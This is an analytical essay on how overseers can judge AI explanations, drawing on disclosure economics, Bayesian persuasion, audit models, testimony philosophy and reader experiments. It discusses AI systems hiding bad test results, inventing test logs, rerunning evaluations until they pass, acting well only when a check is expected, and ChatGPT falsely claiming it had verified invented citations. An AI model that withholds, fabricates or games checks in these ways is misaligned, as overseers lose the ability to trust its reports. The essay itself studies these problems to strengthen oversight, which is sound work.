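Guo, Ustun and Hullman tested this with two small language models, only one of which they had trained on toxic comments. The task was to tell which model had produced a piece of text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can label. An explanation that listed the three most important patterns contained about 96% of the information an ideal reasoner could have used. But when the researchers used another language model as a stand-in for a human judge, its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage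 points with three patterns and 4 with five.

These explanations came from an outside instrument. Whether a model's own words contain facts of this kind is a separate, experimental question.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also use their framework to dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. They argue that an unverifiable explanation can also help, for example by prompting a doctor to rely on information the model doesn't have. That seems right for the explanations they study, which come from a fixed program and so aren't shaped to persuade the reader. But when training or a user's instruction has shaped an explanation to persuade, the overseer needs a way to tell whether it leads her toward the right decision, and verification is one way.

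### Why silence becomes bad news

The proposition assumes that the overseer has all of the system's inputs, but she often doesn't. A coding system runs tests, opens files and reads error messages that she doesn't see, and it may decide which of them to show her. If she can check what it shows her, its messages are what economists call verifiable disclosure.

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom considered a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission when the customer buys more. He can report each piece, conceal it or describe it vaguely, but he can't misreport it, perhaps because the customer can ask for a demonstration. Milgrom showed that the customer should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar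 result that year.

Suppose a coding system has run ten tests on a change, and every result from zero to ten passes is equally likely. The system can show the overseer the test log or leave it out. She rates the change by the number of passes she expects, and a higher rating is better for the system.

If the overseer thinks a system's silence is unrelated to its result, she gives a silent system the average rating, 5. Any system with six or more passes then gets a higher rating by showing its log. Once those systems show their logs, only systems with zero to five passes stay silent, so she should rate a silent system 2.5, and the argument repeats.

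| Results that silence could mean | Rating for silence | Systems that gain by showing the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 passes | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 3 to 5 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

In the end, the overseer should take silence to mean that every test failed, and a vague report to mean the worst result it allows. If a system states that at least six tests passed, the overseer should assume exactly six, because a system with seven passes would have reported seven.

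The system discloses everything although its interests conflict with hers, which free talk could never achieve. The result needs strong assumptions, however.

The overseer must be sure the log is genuine. A language model can write a convincing log of tests it never ran, so the log has to reach her directly from the testing software.

The overseer must also know that a log exists. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the system was able to run the tests. A system with a bad result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no result. By the same reasoning as before, systems with four or fewer passes stay silent, and the overseer gives silent systems a rating of about 4.1, not far below average. About 31% of them are withholding a bad log, but she can't tell which. She can fix this by having the testing software record every run, so that she knows when a log has been withheld.

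Disclosure must also have little downside for the system. If showing the log were as bad for a system as losing three points, systems with five or fewer passes would do better not to show it.

Finally, the overseer has to know which conclusion the system has an incentive to push her toward, and she has to count missing information against the system. If raters treat a missing log as neutral during training, the first step never happens, and the model can learn to leave out bad results.

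### True points from a one-sided source

A system can mislead an overseer without writing a false sentence. In the essay *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs hint at which box it is. For instance, the box with the diamond is more likely to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer tells the two owners that he will argue that the diamond is in the box of whoever pays him more.

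*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) considers how a buyer should treat an arguer who is paid to promote one of two boxes and may legally say only true things. Each point he makes is real evidence, so the buyer seems to have to update on all of them. But he would have found points for the other box if its owner had paid him more.

The buyer can resolve the puzzle by asking how likely she was to hear these points in each case. Suppose an overseer thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right, and forty independent facts bear on it. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the answer if the answer is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong, so one supporting fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the overseer ends up with ten true facts that all support the answer, their value as evidence depends on how she got them.

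| How she got the ten supporting facts | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| She picked ten facts at random and all supported the answer | 58 | 99.6% |
| The system picked ten supporting facts from the forty | 1.02 | 80% |
| She asked for every supporting fact and the system found only ten | 0.0003 | 0.1% |

In the first row, the ratios multiply to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. In the second row, the overseer learns only that the system could find ten supporting facts. It almost certainly could if the answer is right, but it also could 98% of the time if the answer is wrong, because a wrong answer has about sixteen supporting facts on average. The ten points are therefore almost no evidence that the answer is right, although they are all true and relevant.

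In the third row, the same ten facts are strong evidence against the answer, because the other thirty must count against it. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in the discussion below his essay that a listener's confidence should rise while the clever arguer is talking and fall sharply when he stops, because stopping shows he has no more arguments. Another commenter added that the listener can learn something even earlier from weak opening points, because the arguer chose to lead with them. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* treats the missing arguments as censored data in a statistical model and finds that a weak point in favor of a belief can be a good reason to hold that belief less firmly.

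The third row applies only if the overseer knows roughly how many facts there are and the system searched them all. Language models often give a handful of reasons because that is how answers usually look. A model that stops at five may not have listed them all, so its stopping there is weak evidence that there are no more.

The overseer can get stronger evidence by choosing for herself which facts to look up. She can also ask the system for the strongest points on both sides, though a one-sided system might choose the opposing points badly. Or she can ask for more supporting facts. If she asked for twenty instead of ten, a system with a right answer would succeed 93% of the time and one with a wrong answer 13% of the time, a ratio of about 7. She can also have a second system argue the opposite case, which researchers have tested in debate experiments.

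### Who designs the test

The prosecutor from the discussion of reporting rules has less freedom than the clever arguer, who chooses his points after seeing the evidence. The prosecutor must choose an investigation beforehand, and the law requires him to report whatever it finds. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the source of the example, shows that he can still raise the conviction rate from 30% to 60%.

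The judge gains nothing from his report. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70% of defendants who are innocent. With the investigation, she correctly convicts the 30% who are guilty and correctly acquits another 40%, so she is again right 70% of the time. A "guilty" report correctly raises her belief in guilt, but only enough to make her indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

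An explanation can therefore correctly change an overseer's belief without improving her decisions. This is also a reason for the overseer to choose the test herself. A judge who picked the investigation would ask for the one that always finds the truth, and her verdicts would always be correct.

The prosecutor's duty to report also matters, because without it he could secretly run the same investigation twice and show the judge only the result he preferred. The chance of an innocent defendant getting at least one "guilty" result would rise from 43% to 67%. A judge who knew this would put the probability of guilt at 39% after a "guilty" report, and would acquit. With unlimited attempts, a "guilty" report would be no evidence of guilt at all. The same problem arises when an AI system, or a company selling one, can rerun an evaluation until the system passes and report only the pass.

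### Checking a sample

Full disclosure doesn't help an overseer much if she has no time to read it all. A coding system may produce more logs in an hour than she could read in a week, so she will have to check some claims and accept others unchecked. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) work out how much checking is needed to ensure that a system gains nothing by making false reports.

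In their model, a proposer has an action that breaks the rules. If it makes a false report and gets the action approved, it gains V. If the overseer detects the false report, it loses L and doesn't get V. Let p be the probability of detection, which combines the chance that she checks the report with the chance that the check finds the problem. Writing a false report costs C_false and writing an honest one costs C_honest. The expected payoffs are:

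false report: (1 − p)V − pL − C_false

honest report: −C_honest

Honesty pays at least as well when the second is no smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

p × (V + L) ≥ V + C_honest − C_false

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 40 and equal costs, p must be at least 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If a check catches only half of false reports, the overseer has to check 40% of reports.

If a false report costs 5 more to write than an honest one, the necessary detection rate falls to 10%. (Bańka and Chudziak print the two cost terms in swapped positions, which would mean that the overseer has to check more when lying is harder.) For AI systems, the honest report may well cost more, because an honest report on a set of tests requires running them, while a language model can invent the results in a sentence. If the honest report costs 5 more, the necessary detection rate rises to 30%.

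The condition also shows why it helps to break an explanation into specific claims. An overseer can look up whether a trade's risk is under the limit more easily than she can judge a paragraph about why the trade is prudent.

Bańka and Chudziak tested this with two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model, a trader that proposed trades and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. About half of the trades were ambiguous, meaning they only just complied with the limits. In one condition, the trader sent only the proposed trade. In the other, it added a short text and a set of typed claims, which are claims in fixed fields that software can check. The claims covered the trader's intent, whether the risk was within the limit, whether the exposure to price changes was within bounds, and the trader's confidence. The researchers varied how often the risk manager audited the claims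 and how many it checked, and ran 200 trades for each of five random seeds in every setting.

With typed claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of the ambiguous trades. Without them, it approved about 9% with no audits and none when it audited every trade. Across the settings tested, at most about 1% of the approved trades broke the rules.

The audits contributed less to this result than it suggests. Approval of ambiguous trades was just as high when the risk manager never audited anything, because acceptance still depended on the typed claims. The rules told the risk manager to reject borderline trades that lacked them, which made Milgrom's skepticism about silence an explicit instruction. The gap between the two conditions therefore follows largely from the design. The two agents' combined payoff was slightly higher with no audits (1.64 per trade) than with constant ones (1.54),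 because audits had a cost.

The experiment also gives little support to the deterrence condition. With audits on 30% of trades, detection can't exceed 30%. By the formula, deterring lies required a detection rate of 33% in the baseline setting, where the gain was 1 and the penalty 2, and 67% in a setting with more temptation, where the gain was 2 and the penalty 1. So lying was worthwhile in both settings, yet bad approvals were only 0.2% and 0.4%. When the risk manager checked only one of the four claims in each audit, the chance of catching a single false claim was about 7.5%, and bad approvals were still only 0.6%.

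A simpler reading is that GPT-4.1 seldom tried to get a bad trade through with false claims, whatever the incentives in its prompt. That is good news about this model in this game, but an overseer can't infer from it how much auditing would restrain a system that did respond to the incentives. Bańka and Chudziak also acknowledge that their audits always had access to the truth, and that they had no condition in which the trader gave an ordinary written explanation without typed claims. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that checkable claims work better than free text.

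### Formal proof

A formal proof is the extreme case of a checkable explanation. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. If the checker works, no false statement can pass, so the likelihood ratio for a proof that passes is infinite.

Several of the difficulties in this section then disappear. In the audit condition, p is 1 for any false proof, so honesty is the better strategy even without a penalty. A system gains nothing by writing ten drafts, because all ten will fail if the statement is false. A one-sided system does no harm by leaving facts out, because no omitted fact could make a valid proof invalid. An overseer can therefore accept a proof even from a system she knows to be deceptive.

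However, the absence of a proof is only weak evidence here. The system may have failed to find one, as with the test log that might not exist, and many true statements are very hard to prove.

The checker also confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as someone has formalized it. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that it works, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The checker can't detect the omission, so the overseer still has to read the statement, although it is usually much shorter than the proof. Even mathematicians can find this awkward, as the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code showed. For many questions,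 such as whether a contract clause is enforceable, nobody knows how to write an adequate formal statement.

A small risk of a bad formalization removes most of a proof's apparent strength as evidence. Suppose a system can prove a true statement half the time, and there is a 5% chance that the formal version is much weaker than what the overseer meant. The system can prove a weak version 90% of the time, whether or not the intended statement is true. A proof that passes the checker then has a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favor of the intended statement, which would raise the overseer's confidence in that statement from 80% to 98%. If the system writes the formal statement itself, it can look for one that seems right and is easy to prove. If that raised the chance of a weak version to 30%, the ratio would fall to 2.3.

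## Philosophy of testimony: reasons, track record and assurance

When no computer can check an answer and the overseer can't follow every step herself, she has to take the system's word for something. Philosophers call telling someone that something is so "testimony". Since the eighteenth century they have disagreed about what a hearer needs before she may believe what she is told.

### Trust by default

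Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the first view to Hume and the second to Thomas Reid. Reid thought that God or nature had given people dispositions to tell the truth and to believe one another, along with some sense of when not to trust a speaker.

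Both views have awkward consequences. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker objects that default trust would let a reader believe an anonymous blogger merely because she knows nothing against him. Reductionists have trouble explaining why a traveler who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems right to believe him, even though she knows almost nothing about him.

C. A. J. Coady, a non-reductionist, raised a more general difficulty. To find out whether people usually tell the truth, a hearer might compare Alice's report with Bill's, but then she needs a reason to trust Bill. If she compares his with Carly's, she needs a reason to trust Carly. Nor does she have time to confirm enough history and medicine for herself. Fricker's answer is that the hearer doesn't need a verdict on testimony in general. She needs grounds for trusting this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. (Fricker exempts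 young children, who have to trust their parents before they could have any such grounds.)

The usual arguments for default trust don't carry over well to AI systems. The dispositions Reid described belong to people. Coady argued, roughly, that if a community's reports weren't mostly true, nobody could work out what its words meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists this as an argument from comprehensibility. But a language model uses words whose meanings people have already settled, so its sentences would be just as intelligible if most of them were false.

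Fricker's demand for grounds specific to the speaker and the subject suits AI systems better. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that no single figure can describe a chatbot's reliability, because the error rate depends on the model, the topic, the wording of the question and the date.

An overseer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because both sides agree that evidence about the speaker can override any default. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver may have some reason to believe the descriptions, but he loses it if he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. An overseer is in the same position when she reads a coding system's summary of a file and then learns from the log that the system never opened it.

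### Argument and authority

Goldman's main question is how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments the experts give;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

An overseer can look for all five in an AI system, even when the disagreement is between one system and herself.

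Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can support a conclusion. In direct justification, the hearer judges the premises and sees that they support the conclusion, so the speaker hardly matters. In indirect justification, the hearer can't judge the argument but infers from how well the speaker argues that the speaker knows the subject. In Goldman's example, one expert in a debate rebuts every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never manages to rebut hers. A novice can notice this without being able to assess a single rebuttal.

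For AI systems, indirect justification is weaker than direct justification. Goldman thought quick, smooth replies were poor evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. They are even poorer evidence from a language model, which can fluently rebut almost any objection within seconds.

Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim for arguments in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. An expert's opinion is normally evidence because the facts give rise to good arguments, and good arguments give rise to the opinion. A hearer who has the arguments in front of her no longer needs the opinion as a sign that they exist. In symbols:

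P(claim is true | argument and speaker) = P(claim is true | argument)

This holds for a formal proof that a computer has checked. It fails to the extent that the hearer can't evaluate the argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps all being right. A careful system gets each step right 99% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. If the overseer can check all ten steps and finds them right, she doesn't need to know which system wrote them. If she can check only seven and finds those right, the argument has a 97% chance of being sound if the careful system wrote it and a 73% chance if the careless one did. If she can't check any, the chances are 90% and 35%.

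The speaker's authority may matter even when the listener can check every step, because an argument outside mathematics may leave something out, as the clever arguer's did. Yudkowsky allows that a better authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence and to have taken it into account. An overseer who relies on the system's knowledge must also trust it to disclose that counterevidence.

AI systems add a complication, because the argument a system presents may not be what led it to the answer. Suppose a system is right about 99% of questions in some field, but its explanations are equally weak for its right and wrong answers. An overseer who finds one of these explanations unconvincing should still be 99% confident in the answer. The track record is evidence of how reliable the process behind the answers is, and the overseer still needs that evidence after reading an argument that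 may be separate from the process.

### Agreement, credentials and interests

An overseer who can't judge an argument might ask a second system. Goldman shows how much its agreement is worth. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be the events that the first and the second source accept it. The likelihood ratio for both accepting it is:

P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)

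The last two terms are the second source's contribution, which depends on how often it agrees with the first source when the first is right, compared with when the first is wrong. If these rates are equal, the second opinion adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of even a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

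Suppose one AI system accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 4. Agreement from an equally good and fully independent system would raise the ratio to 16. But if the second system learned from much the same text, and accepts 90% of the true claims that the first accepts and 60% of the false ones, its agreement multiplies the ratio by only 1.5, for a total of 6. Agreement from another copy of the first system might add almost nothing.

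Goldman describes two ways for a second source to be at least partly independent. It can reach the claim by its own route, like a second eyewitness, or it can examine the first source's reasons and look for objections the first missed. An overseer could ask one system to read a program for errors and another to run it, since two models reading the same code might well overlook the same mistake.

Explanations can also show that agreement is weaker than it looks. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, two detectives each report that a theft had exactly one culprit, but one thinks Steph did it alone and the other thinks Seth did. Their evidence conflicts, yet someone who hears only the reports will take each as support for the other. Similarly, two AI systems can recommend the same repair after diagnosing different faults.

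In Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement, because the people who award them have judged that the candidate knows what they consider the field's basic facts and methods. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a score on a standard test. A medical exam samples a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because people who can answer its questions can usually handle much of the rest. An overseer can't assume that a language model's abilities go together in the same way, and the model may also have seen the questions during training.

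A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies but only 5% of company-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions. Suppose both groups tested equally good drugs and the nonprofit studies were always right. Then the company studies reported at most 13% of the bad drugs as bad, and a company study that didn't reach an unfavorable conclusion had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.15 in the drug's favor. The true ratio may be higher, because companies may have funded trials of more promising drugs.

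For an AI system, the relevant interests include the developer's and whatever its training rewarded. Goldman worries most about a bias shared by a whole field, because a novice who consults more experts will only hear the same bias repeated. If several developers trained their models to please users, asking all of those models doesn't protect the overseer from flattery.

Some philosophers doubt that novices can use these sources at all, because it takes expertise to judge whether two experts are independent or whether a credential means anything. The objection is weaker for track records, which a novice can sometimes check for herself.

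### A hundred right answers

Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. But if she can't judge answers in the field, how can she tell which of the expert's past answers were right? Goldman answers that she may later be able to check a statement she can't check now. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could have said whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Many of an AI system's answers become checkable in this way. For example, an overseer can wait to see whether a forecast comes true, or try a program to see whether it runs.

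Suppose an overseer has checked a hundred of a system's answers and all were right. A system that is 99% reliable would achieve this 37% of the time, and one that is 90% reliable less than 0.003% of the time. The more reliable system is therefore about 13,800 times as likely to produce this record. Each right answer multiplies that ratio by 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90), and a wrong answer divides it by ten. With one mistake in the hundred, the ratio would be about 1,250.

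The same record is much less informative about some other alternatives. The last three rows of the table concern a system that is 99% reliable when it expects a check and gives a false answer when it doesn't.

| Alternative to a system that is always 99% reliable | Likelihood ratio of 100 right answers |
|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 13,800 |
| 95% reliable | 62 |
| 98% reliable | 2.8 |
| Behaves well when it expects a check, and recognizes every check | 1 |
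| The same, but mistakes 1 check in 100 for ordinary use | 2.7 |
| The same, but mistakes 1 check in 20 for ordinary use | 169 |

If the system recognizes every check, a million right answers would be no better evidence than a hundred. The overseer learns more by making her checks harder to recognize, for instance by choosing at random which answers to examine after they are all in. A system that takes this policy into account may behave well on everything she could examine, which is useful in itself. But it can often detect from the question alone that nobody will be able to check the answer. For example, nobody can check whether a patient would have recovered on a different drug, and a perfect record on checkable questions doesn't show how an untrustworthy system would answer that question.

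The track record also has to belong to the system that is now answering. Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because a developer can change one between conversations without telling its users. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or the developer may have fixed only that answer. After such a change, the overseer can't apply the old record in full to the new version, even though the product has kept its name.

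An overseer also can't use a perfect track record to learn how often the system gives convincing explanations for wrong answers, because the record contains none.

### Assurance

In *Getting told and being believed*, Moran (2005) distinguishes believing a statement from believing the speaker. He argues that when a speaker tells someone something, the speaker freely takes responsibility for its truth, and so gives the hearer a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view. On this view, treating a statement as a sign, like a thermometer reading, as the discussion so far has done, misses what happens when one person tells another something.

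Edward Hinchman, also writing in 2005, argued that to tell a hearer something, a speaker must intend her to gain a reason to believe it, to recognize that intention, and to gain the reason directly from recognizing it. The hearer must recognize all three intentions.

Suppose a colleague tells the overseer that he has tested the backups. His fingerprints on the equipment would be evidence that he had been there, whatever he intended. But his assurance counts as a reason only because he meant it to, and defenders of the assurance view conclude that it can't be evidence. As Nickel describes the view, someone who believes Frost when he says that Shakespeare's diaries aren't in the library doesn't treat his word as another piece of evidence to weigh against the rest.

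Being intended to persuade probably doesn't stop something from being evidence. A job applicant intends her degree to impress an employer, but the degree can still be evidence. Jennifer Lackey's more serious objection is that a sincere speaker can take full responsibility for a claim and still be hopelessly unreliable, in which case the assurance gives the hearer no good reason to believe it. If a defender of the assurance view replies that the speaker must also be reliable, the hearer's reason for belief seems to come entirely from that reliability.

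Lackey supports this with an example about an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows the friend as well as you do, overhears. The friend has assured only you, yet it's hard to see how your belief could be any better supported than Evelyn's.

Moran's version of the view can account for unreliable speakers. A speaker makes a statement a reason to believe by taking responsibility for it, but whether it is a *good* reason depends on further facts, including whether the speaker is reliable. This defends the view but makes it less useful to an overseer, who mostly wants to know whether the reason is a good one.

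Other defenders reply that you, unlike Evelyn, can complain to your friend that he told you otherwise if the shop turns out to be closed, and can refer the challenge to him if someone questions your belief. This is a real difference in what each of you may demand from the friend, but it doesn't make the shop more likely to be open.

Paul Faulkner gives the reply most useful to an overseer, and *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) discusses his theory. On his theory, a hearer who trusts a speaker expects him to be truthful for the reason that she depends on him. Social norms support this expectation, since a speaker who betrays it loses credibility and much else that depends on credibility. Where these norms work, a speaker's willingness to tell you something makes it more likely to be true. Assurance then counts as evidence after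 all, for the same reason that penalties can keep a signal honest. This would also explain why Evelyn does so well, since she benefits from the care your friend took on your behalf.

### Whether an AI system can assure anyone

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three reasons philosophers give for denying that a machine can testify: it has no intentions, nobody can judge it as a rational and responsible agent, and people can rely on it but can't trust it as they would a friend, who could betray them. Fricker regards recorded train announcements as "fake testimony", but adds that discovering that a machine is speaking doesn't take away a passenger's grounds for believing what she hears. Those grounds came from the way the railway produces its announcements, not from anyone's assurance.

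Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier proposed an intermediate category, "quasi-testimony". Álvarez and Espinosa describe it as output that resembles testimony but comes from a source that lacks certain features of a human speaker, such as being open to moral and social sanction. Álvarez and Espinosa reject the term for generative AI because they think testimony makes sense only within human social norms. Freiman now prefers "AI-testimony", and gives three conditions for it. The output must state a proposition, the system must produce and deliver it without any other human's direct involvement, and it must seem to the hearer similar to what a person would say. A false answer can meet all three conditions as easily as a true one, so an overseer can use the label to identify what kind of source she has, but not to decide whether to believe it.

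Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an AI system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model further trained for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second. Users can complain to it, and it may apologize, but it has no reputation among acquaintances to lose.

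Magnus reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that trusting a person presupposes that she knows what she is talking about and is sincere, and that a chatbot can have neither knowledge nor sincerity because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. He adds that it cannot be an authority, because it has only a model of how people talk and no independent connection to what they talk about. His example is a 2023 case in which a court fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, although it could not consult any.

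Two parts of this argument need qualification. First, speakers can be good sources without believing what they say. In one of Lackey's cases, a creationist teacher tells her pupils what the textbooks say about human evolution. She doesn't believe it, but the pupils can still learn it from her because what she says depends on the books.

Magnus's picture of chatbots has also dated, since many systems can now search databases and run code. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes the difference better, in terms of whether a changed fact, or an error someone has just made, can reach the system and alter its output. A model that works from its training alone inherits the corrections people made to the text it learned from, but it can't detect a fresh error. A connection to a laboratory instrument, a database or a test suite may let it do so for the questions that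 connection covers. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" can therefore be well supported when it comes from a calibrated test, but poorly supported when a model writes it because such figures are typical of that kind of text.

If the lawyers' chatbot had been able to search a legal database, its claim to have checked could have been true, but the lawyers would still have needed a record of the search. Reynolds's theory predicts which connections help with which tasks, but these predictions still need testing.

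In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) set aside the question of whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They would base trust in a system on competence it can demonstrate, on whether others can show its claims to be false, and on good intellectual habits. In the terms of the older debate, this is a reductionist position, and it requires no assurance from the system.

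Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, objects that people already treat AI systems as more than instruments such as thermometers. They argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed by evasive answers. Yet people dismiss whatever the same systems say about their own inner states. Petruzella considers this inconsistent unless something other than convenience justifies the difference.

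An overseer can build a track record for a system's statements about history or chemistry by checking them against the facts, but she can't do this for its claim to find a problem interesting. Petruzella also describes a "credibility trap". If a developer has trained a model to deny having experiences, its denials may only reflect the training, and the same goes for a model trained to claim experiences or to profess uncertainty about them. If the training would have produced the same words whether or not they were true, the words have a likelihood ratio of 1.

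But Petruzella is right that self-reports should not all be treated alike. When a model says it is 90% sure of an answer, the overseer can check whether 90% of such answers are correct. A statement such as "I relied on the precedents" is harder to check because it concerns the model's own workings, but the overseer can still test it with related questions.

### People who can answer for the statement

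If the system can't take responsibility, perhaps its developer can, or the company that offers it to the public. Philosophers often argue this way about machines. On this view, a person who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it.

Courts have begun to do something similar. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose website chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles they did not hold, as Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI*. The court ordered the clinic to stop, though the judgment was not yet final in June. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party, and a Canadian decision of 2024 had gone the same way. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the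 dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) names Air Canada as the company in a Canadian case. English law is less settled because its rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, as Young (2026) points out in *When chatbots mislead*.

The German ruling held the clinic that used the chatbot responsible, not the developer of the underlying model. That makes sense for statements about doctors' titles, because the clinic knew which titles its doctors held and could have checked what the chatbot told visitors. But when a chatbot gives a diagnosis or defends a proof, perhaps no one at the company using it or at the developer has considered the claim.

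A company can still accept liability for statements that nobody there has read, but it resembles an insurer more than a witness. Suppose it earns 10 cents per answer, one wrong answer in a hundred leads to a successful claim, and a claim costs $200 on average. Each wrong answer then costs the company $2 on average, so it makes money as long as fewer than 5% of its answers are wrong. An overseer who knew these figures could infer that the company expects an error rate below 5%, but not which answers are wrong. The company would also back a good explanation no more than a bad one. If it tells her in its terms of use to verify everything herself, it has declined to give even this much assurance.

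Assurance for a particular answer has to come from someone who has examined it. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, in which a human asserts something through the system. The lawyers in Magnus's example did something close to this when they submitted ChatGPT's citations to a judge. They vouched for the citations, and the court fined them when the citations proved false. How much a person's word adds depends on what they did before giving it. A lawyer who looks up each case adds a great deal, but one who is merely convinced by the chatbot's explanation knows little more than the overseer would from reading it herself.

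## Experiments with people who read AI explanations

When someone vouches for an AI system's answer because its explanation convinced her, her endorsement is only as reliable as her conviction. Experimenters can measure that reliability by showing people explanations of both right and wrong answers, knowing which are which, and recording how much each explanation changes what people believe.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with AI, found that explanations did not significantly improve the results on average. It pooled 370 effect sizes from a smaller number of experiments, since one experiment can supply several. An average near zero could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that some help readers while others mislead them. To tell which, experimenters have to look at right and wrong answers separately.

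### How well readers tell right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Each participant judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice exam questions or to trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence in each answer, a probability that participants never saw.

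The researchers scored readers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Readers scored 0.59 with GPT-3.5, 0.60 with PaLM 2 and 0.59 with GPT-4o, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached readers through the explanations.

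An AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a weak likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader sorts explanations into convincing and unconvincing. She would score 0.59 if she were convinced by the explanations for 59% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. She would also score 0.59 if those figures were 90% and 72%, a ratio of 1.25. In that second case, if she began 80% confident that an answer was right, a convincing explanation should raise her confidence to only 83%, while an unconvincing one should lower it to 59%.

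The easily pleased reader is the more realistic of the two, at least for the exam questions, where participants mostly erred by being too confident. In the groups that read GPT-3.5's explanations, participants' stated confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. Participants who thought they knew the subject were no better at matching their confidence to the model's accuracy, and their AUC was not reliably higher (0.60 against 0.58).

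Even 0.59 may overstate how much the explanations helped. Participants also saw the questions, so some of their success may have come from recognizing a hard question or knowing the answer.

### Length and stated confidence

In a second experiment with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain their answers in different ways. Each explanation included the phrase "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with long reasons, short reasons or none. A typical long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and a bare statement of confidence had nine.

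Readers were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements. The researchers report these comparisons as Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios. For short reasons versus none, the data were more than 100 times as probable if the reasons raised confidence as if they had no effect. For telling right answers from wrong ones, the data were about four times as probable if length had no effect as if it did.

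Stated confidence also had a strong effect, although the researchers had made it uninformative by spreading the three wordings evenly across the questions. Explanations were about as likely to include "I am sure" when the model had no grounds for confidence as when it did. Readers could not have known this, and it was reasonable for them to take the words at face value.

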